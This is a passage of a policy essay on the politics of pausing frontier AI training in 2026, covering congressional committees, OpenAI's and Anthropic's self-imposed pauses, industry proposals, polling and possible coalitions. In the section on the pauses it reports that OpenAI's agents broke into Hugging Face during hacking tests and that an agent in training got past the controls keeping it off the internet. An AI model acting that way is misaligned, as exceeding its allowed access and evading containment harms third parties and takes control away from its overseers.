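Democrats also disagree about who should write AI bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees have since lobbied against one because it would take subjects away from their committees. Zoe Lofgren, who will probably lead the Science Committee, has named AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. In the Senate,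 Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both houses, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on a joint committee.

The dispute is partly about status, but its outcome would affect how well Congress could defend a pause. Callander warns that when several agencies share a subject, companies take their case to the friendliest one, and they can do the same with committees. A single committee would build up staff who could answer the companies' technical claims, but lobbyists would have only one set of members to win over. A select committee also expires with the Congress that creates it, so the House would have to vote for it again in January 2029, while the committees that oppose it would continue.

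## The training pauses AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026

The only halts in frontier training so far are the ones OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026, so Congress has never had to defend an AI pause. The heads of both companies have since asked for limits on the whole industry. This is some evidence against the prediction that AI companies would fight any restriction, but the limits they want are much milder than a pause.

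### How each pause began and ended

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company would seldom have to stop under the new policy.

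In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's first pause came in August, a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

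On September 20 an agent in another training run got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools. On November 30 it wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It did not say whether training had resumed.

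Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the delay did not follow an accident. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend, he said. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

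Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also keeps selling its existing models. It has stopped releasing new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned summary of other outlets' reporting.

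| Self-imposed pause | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unknown |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | In force until at least January |

### What the two companies want

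Amodei considers an AI pause infeasible and undesirable. He worries about authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he writes, "we would stop". He does want Congress to make the industry slow down.

His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the speed of development, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The November essay turned these ideas into five principles for a law:

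- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do at large banks.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
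- An agency would set capability thresholds, and block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without good enough safeguards.

The last principle would amount to an AI pause whenever safeguards fell behind, because it would impose a binding halt on training above some level of capability. Amodei therefore seems to object only to a general halt. But an agency would first have to set the thresholds and then decide that a company had failed to meet the safety requirements, and companies could lobby over both decisions. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, answered that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

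The blogger thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts it would have much force. He points out that the major developers already test their models, and that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy separately. He also thinks evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The comparison with banking is not very reassuring either, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its weaknesses and did not make it fix them.

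OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

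One proposal is to limit progress as measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The limit would mostly restrict pretraining, where models learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its perplexity, so a company could keep making progress under the limit, as banks did under Glass-Steagall's revenue cap.

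The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than either proposal. Trump signed it on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord and argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause, which supports his argument.

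### Whether anyone can check the delay

On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, readers of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the delay was real. One reader, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use the time for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. An inspector could confirm that no large run had started in November, but not that Anthropic would have started one without the pause.

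There is some evidence that the delay happened. Anthropic had disclosed it in late October in the prospectus for its share offering, describing it as a postponement of more than a month to protect model weights from theft. American law makes a company liable to investors for important false statements in a prospectus, even honest mistakes, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to invent the delay. The law gives investors less protection against a flattering account of the company's reasons.

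Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal data can correct its claims only if the company lets them publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff this autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's contribution to the research explained much of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker.

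### Capture, marketing or conviction

Critics say Anthropic's position is selfish because strict rules would lock in the company's dominance and frightening predictions advertise its products. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both criticisms in June.

Critics usually object first to who would write and apply the rules. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that almost everyone qualified to audit a frontier developer belongs to a movement that Anthropic and its backers have funded, so mandatory audits would put Anthropic's friends inside rival companies. The piece claims more control than it documents. But the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and a law could reasonably require them to disclose their funding and bar them from auditing competitors of companies in which their donors own shares.

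HotAir also reprints a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations. The largest current models use about 10^27, so the definition would cover models trained with 1 percent as much computing. California's law uses 10^26. If the claim is right, the draft could cover many companies that are far from the frontier. Amodei says he wants to exempt small companies, and points out that key parts of the California and New York laws apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Startups reply that they still bear some of the cost. The low threshold would matter much less if the bill also had a revenue test.

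Other critics focus less on whether Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, who made the capture charge against the waiting period, also argues that someone who truly believed frontier AI could end humanity should not be running Anthropic.

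The accusation of marketing rests on timing. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The rise suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm, which weakens the claim that it was a great sacrifice. This is weak evidence, though, because investors had known about the postponement since October and other news may have moved the price.

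Defenders argue that Anthropic has done more than a publicity campaign would require. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Its staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei has also said that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding ways to break into software. All of these figures come from Anthropic, but moving more than 100 people would be hard to fake for long because their colleagues and rival employers would notice.

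### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics and defenders could both be right about Amodei. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a similar case in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Laws in parts of the American South banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Lord's day was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to reward them.

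Yandle's theory improves on Stigler's by explaining why some industries get the regulation they want and others don't. An industry that asks only for its own profit looks greedy, while a moral campaign without rich allies may run out of money. Regulation backed by both an industry and a moral campaign should last longer, so an AI pause would be more secure if some companies profited from it.

Companies that stand to profit from a law may also change what it requires. In the late 1970s, American environmentalists wanted cleaner power plants, and coal producers in the East wanted to stop utilities from switching to cleaner coal from the West. The environmentalists, who were sincere, helped to pass a rule that made every new coal plant install equipment to remove sulfur from its smoke, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981)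 that this cost billions of dollars more than necessary and might make the air dirtier in some places, partly because utilities would run their old plants longer.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later helped fund Leading the Future, applied Yandle's theory to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act as a reform that big banks had captured. The example is poor because the largest banks spent years lobbying against the act and got little from the 2018 rollback. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in companies that strict AI rules would burden.

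A better test of Amodei's plan is whether any part of it would enrich Anthropic without making anyone safer. Two of his proposals are the opposite of what a company trying to profit from regulation would want. He would let states pass stricter laws than Congress, and he would not let companies escape lawsuits by showing that they had complied with federal law. His proposals on China look more commercial. He wants to stop chip sales to China, end Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, and act against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Each of these might slow a dangerous competitor, but would also help Anthropic keep customers who might otherwise buy a cheaper Chinese model.

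Bootleggers support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they can keep selling. Anthropic would benefit similarly if the industry slowed down while existing models stayed on sale, but not from a long pause on frontier training, which would also stop its own next model. If profit is part of its motive, Anthropic should support slowing down and oppose a pause, as it does. A sincere belief that authoritarian states would overtake a paused America leads to the same position, so the position alone doesn't show which motive matters more.

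### Why a company would want a rule that binds it

AI companies have their own collective action problem. Suppose two developers have both paused, and each benefits every month because the shared pause lowers a risk they both take seriously.

| | The rival stays paused | The rival resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays paused | 4 | –8 |
| The company resumes | 10 | 0 |

Resuming is better for the company whatever its rival does. It gets 10 points a month instead of 4 if the rival stays paused, and 0 instead of –8 if the rival resumes. The rival faces the same choice, so both resume and get 0, although each would get 4 if both stayed paused. A legal penalty of more than 8 points a month for resuming would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company did. A penalty of 7 points would work only if each company expected the other to stay paused.

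A company might also keep pausing only as long as its rival does. If it secretly resumes, it gains 6 extra points a month until the rival notices and resumes too, after which it gets 0 a month instead of the 4 it got while both paused. If the rival notices after one month, the cheater's gain is gone six weeks later, but if the rival takes six months to notice, the gain lasts another nine months. Training is hard to see from outside, which makes a voluntary pause fragile and Anthropic's delay hard to check.

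Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks alone, but none of it if a law made every company wait. The leading company can therefore want a legal delay that it would not choose by itself. Anthropic currently waits 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one, about a fifth of the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

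Companies could try to agree among themselves to pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though consensus was expected to be difficult. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that restricts them all.

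A company that thinks the danger is small gets nothing from a shared pause, so it has no reason to want the law. After Amodei's September essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the other developers that they could police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission. A company that is behind also has reason to object if a limit would stop it before it catches up.

### What rivals did in the meantime

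Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in the two months after the September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after it, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. On November 9 Anthropic released two more models, including its most powerful yet, which it restricted to vetted organizations. Three weeks later it announced its hold on new frontier releases. Its head of research products, Dianne Penn, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier.

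Unreleased models are a larger gap in the voluntary pauses. People familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had models far more capable than anything on sale and considered them too dangerous to release. A company can still use an unreleased model for research, which may be its most valuable use. For that reason, Amodei's plan covers internal use, and a voluntary halt to releases does little to slow the race.

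Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month of 2026. On November 4, Moonshot AI published a model that scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. An American law would not stop Chinese companies from training models in China. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most in ordinary times, so a 90-day delay that China did not match could use up between a quarter and a half of it. He expects export controls to make up for that loss. If they don't, even the companies that asked for the law would have a reason to want shorter waiting periods.

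## Who makes up the AI safety constituency

If the companies that asked for limits came to want weaker ones, a pause would need other defenders. In the first section's worked example, 200 million adults each had the same $1,000 stake, which was too small to make any of them act. The people who want stricter limits on AI are more varied. Some work at the companies, a few are billionaires, and others live beside proposed data center sites. Many have far more at stake than the average citizen, and some already belong to organizations with paid staff. But few of them are asking for an AI pause.

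### What the public says it wants

In an Associated Press-NORC poll from September 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026). Earlier that year, 65 percent of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

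The size of the majority depends on the alternative in the question. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted speed even if that meant sacrificing rules. That question did not mention China, but most voters still favored caution in polls that did. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a rush to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a similar preference from February.

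People who want AI development to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tested the difference by having 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results.

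| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78–8 for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66–21 for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63–17 for the ban |

An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but the second result goes against what many of the group's allies want. Companies could also use it to attack a pause. Most voters would oppose them if they asked Congress to repeal the pause without a replacement, but might well side with them by three to one if they offered mandatory standards instead. The companies could then lobby over the details of those standards, as the banks did with Dodd-Frank.

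Polls with different wording can't show a trend, but some pollsters have asked the same question more than once. Fox News found 63 percent of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. A rise that long doesn't look like the brief alarm Downs described, though it has not yet been tested by a year with little AI news.

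Young people have soured on AI quickly, but older voters are more likely to see regulating it as urgent. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a May poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over.

### How much the issue weighs

In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent said crucial and 33 percent said major.

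Voters could give that answer about any number of issues, so it doesn't show that AI was a leading one. In CBS's exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). NBC's question also combined two subjects, so its results don't distinguish voters who fear superintelligence from those who fear higher electricity bills.

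Voters rank AI low when polls compare it with other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first, with 84 percent. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. An opinion column, The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), cites a New York Times/Siena survey that ranked AI and data centers 19th. Its source for that figure is Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy official who founded a technology trade group.

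An issue in eleventh place can still support a lasting lobby. Gun policy scored 45 percent in Pew's survey and abortion 46 percent, and both have supported permanent lobbies for decades. Those lobbies depend on people who vote mainly on one issue, as many NRA members do. None of these polls measures how many people vote mainly on AI.

AI also matters more to Democratic voters, 54 percent of whom called it very important in a Pew survey, compared with 34 percent of Republican voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mostly for Republican candidates. A Republican senator could probably vote to loosen a pause without losing these voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that he expects legislators to fear voters on this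 issue much more than they fear the industry's money. That seems right for the months after an election in which candidates ran against data centers, but it is much less certain for a vote on a technical amendment three years later.

### The employees

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same collective action problem that the two paused developers faced in the previous section.

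The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) also lists Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Since a chief executive signed the petition, it was hardly a revolt by employees against their employers.

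The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports it, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it distinguishes preparing to intervene from intervening, and avoids words like "pause". People could therefore sign it even if they thought a slowdown would never be necessary. The signatures show that more than a thousand insiders are worried about where the race is going, but not how many would defend a halt to their own work.

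Employees had a more measurable effect on election money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff objected strongly to the super PAC's campaign against Alex Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October. The network finished the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan, so Brockman's second gift would have more than doubled that. He may also have doubted that the money was working, as Sam Altman said publicly that autumn.

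During a pause, AI company employees would be the safety constituency's best-informed witnesses. They would know if their company had trained a forbidden model under another name, and only one of them would need to report it. Wiblin writes in his account of the new Congress that few things did more to build support there than the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September with a warning about the technology.

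But employees would also lose a lot. If a researcher held $2 million in company shares and a pause halved their price, she would lose $1 million, as much as the citizen in the first section's example would gain in a thousand years. Companies might lay off people whose work the pause stopped, and the employees who most wanted a pause might leave the industry and lose their access to information. A pause law could help by protecting and paying whistleblowers, including former employees.

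### The donors

A few rich people have paid for much of AI safety research and advocacy. The largest funder for years was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been another major donor. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's own co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company's share offering in November will make that easier.

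Nobody can calculate what share of all this money is tied to Anthropic, because many nonprofits don't have to name their donors publicly. A rough estimate is possible for Public First, which says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and that money could not go to elections. If the two sums don't overlap, the network had at least $103 million and Anthropic supplied up to 39 percent of it. If the $63 million includes everything Anthropic's money paid for, the share could be as high as 63 percent. Neither estimate includes the $1 million that Sledge says Amodei gave personally, or the gifts from Anthropic's researchers.

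In Olson's theory, a single donor with a large enough stake can solve a group's collective action problem, and these donors have partly done that. But whoever pays for a movement also influences what it asks for. Amodei thinks a general pause is undesirable, so Anthropic, the biggest company behind safety politics, would not want to defend one. A pause would also shrink the fortunes that pay for advocacy, just as the companies began to lobby harder. If it halved Anthropic's value, the founders could give away only half as much.

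The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, depends less on donors from the AI industry. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Independent funding lets an organization keep calling for a ban when industry donors would prefer standards, but very few organizations have it.

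### People who live near data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. The Free Press Journal gives a total of 41, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports 45 and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports 47. The totals differ because they include different measures, but in each count the industry won only once. That was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a measure that would only have required public hearings before the local government approved large projects.

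The most common kind of measure, especially in the Midwest, was a limit on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts, rather than a ban, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some measures were temporary, lasting 180 days, for example. Ohio voted on 21 measures, and the 11 that were bans won about 73 percent of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that put a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data center.

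WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she does not oppose AI. Still, the vote had some connection to AI. CBS News found that people who think AI will do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who think it will help society were more open to one.

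These residents are not a diffuse interest in Olson's sense. A family beside a proposed site could lose sleep and part of its home's value, and a town is small enough that people notice who attends the meetings. Conserve Ohio, a statewide group, also made organizing easier by helping more than a dozen communities write their measures. It now wants a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot banning data centers in Ohio that draw more than 25 megawatts.

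The votes are a poor guide to national opinion, because towns where few people objected did not hold one. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 percent of adults opposed data centers in their communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). That is a majority, but well below 73 percent. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that the measures ranged from outright bans to rules about approvals and zoning. It opposes the national ban that Senator Bernie Sanders called for in response, arguing that it would hurt innovation and involve the federal government in local land use.

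The residents would be uncertain allies during a pause. WVXU expects projects that already have permits to go ahead mostly as planned, and a halt to training would not close any of them. If a pause led companies to cancel construction, the residents would have what they wanted and could stop organizing. If construction continued, they would keep fighting, but over zoning and electricity bills. Their most useful contribution might be the local limits, which would stay in force without any effort and make it harder for companies to add computing power during the pause.

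### Unions and creative workers

Unions solve Olson's problem by bargaining for contracts, which keeps members paying dues whether or not they care about politics. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118, partly over AI. The writers won a rule that studios can't make them use AI, and the actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital copy of them. The American Federation of Teachers has helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to Gage.

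Labor unions would still have staff and money ten years into a pause, which few safety organizations could promise. But they mainly want control over how employers use AI, and a pause on training would give them little of it, since existing models already threaten their members' work. Construction unions would probably oppose a pause if it reduced data center construction, which employs their members.

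The same difficulty applies to families and churches. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump should listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. A parent who fears what a chatbot might say to a teenager is worried about a product already on sale.

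### Whether they could form a coalition

The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull offers a more hopeful theory than Olson's. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he studied consumer protection, retailing, credit, medicines and farming in several countries, and argued that weakly organized groups win quite often. He thought their main difficulty was persuading legislators that their demands were more legitimate than an industry's, rather than organizing. They did this by forming what he called "legitimacy coalitions" with companies and regulators, around a story that connected their cause to the public interest, such as protecting people from harm or giving them access to something they needed.

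Trumbull's coalitions resemble Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that the moral campaigners benefit from the alliance at least as much as the companies do. AI safety has the beginnings of such a coalition. Anthropic, OpenAI, more than a thousand employees and many members of Congress can all say that people should stay in control of AI, and about 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that this should be a government priority. But the industry can make a similar public-interest argument about access. If companies said that a pause was keeping cancer drugs from patients, they would be pursuing their own interests in the name of the public, and patients' groups might join them.

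The members of a safety coalition would also want different things from a law.

| Group | What most of it wants | Whether a training pause provides it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Safety rules, lower bills and a lead over China | In part |
| Employees who signed the letter | The means to slow every company together | Yes, if it binds every company |
| Anthropic and its donors | Enforceable standards and short waits | More than they want |
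| Residents near data centers | Fewer data centers nearby | Only if building stops |
| Unions and creative workers | Control over how employers use AI | No |

Members of a coalition like this can agree that AI companies have too much freedom, but they would find it harder to agree on why a pause should continue. The companies could buy off some of them separately, for example by offering residents cheaper electricity or actors better contracts, without giving up anything important to their training plans.

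### Leicht's case against asking for a pause

Leicht expects this coalition to fail and thinks it would do harm even if it succeeded. In his essay against the data center moratorium, he argues to readers who care only about preventing catastrophe that the alliance against federal preemption of state AI laws worked because its members only had to agree to stop something. To pass a pause, they would have to agree on its contents, and the groups worried about jobs and the environment have larger constituencies than the groups worried about catastrophe. Safety advocates might therefore get a halt without the chip export ban it needs, or limits on releasing models but not on using them internally.

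He also worries that Congress would pass the domestic part and promise to deal with the rest later, because politicians would want a victory before the 2028 presidential primaries and a treaty would take years. He considers this worse than passing nothing, because AI development would move to countries where American voters could not influence it. Some polling supports his fear. In Fox News's May survey, 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI on its own rather than coordinate with other countries.

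Leicht argues that an attempt to pause AI would do damage even if it failed. Moderate legislators could condemn the pause to show that they were not against technology, and careful proposals would suffer by association. He would rather start with transparency and incident reporting, then build up independent auditing, and pass narrow laws once audits had shown where they were needed.

Advocates of radical demands often hope to make milder ones look reasonable. Leicht replied that no moderates were offering a milder version of a pause, but Amodei, Altman and Representative Lori Trahan have since proposed limits that fit that description fairly well. The pause movement doesn't deserve much credit for these proposals, because the summer's accidents are a likelier cause. In his essay, Amodei also rejects a pause while asking for something gentler, as Leicht predicted moderates would.

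Podcast host Rob Wiblin wants bills drafted now because he thinks willingness to act could soon be "10 or 100 times greater" after another accident. He expects the better-informed groups to rally around a simple demand to ban superintelligence. But he also expects legislators who know little about the subject to join the debate then, and some of them may want to hurt the companies rather than write a workable rule, which is close to what Leicht fears.

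Leicht and Wiblin disagree about politics largely because they disagree about the danger. Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with several competing companies and most of the supply chain in democracies, so he sees little reason to risk disrupting it. Wiblin thinks that without a slowdown, disaster is more likely than not. If he is right, even a badly drafted pause could be better than none, unless it moved the work to a less careful country.

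Congress could reduce the timing problem by writing a pause that took effect only when China and other named countries had accepted the same limits. Politicians could vote for it before the primaries, and no company would have to stop while its foreign competitors continued. But every named country would have a veto over the pause, and companies could concentrate their lobbying on whichever government was least willing to join.
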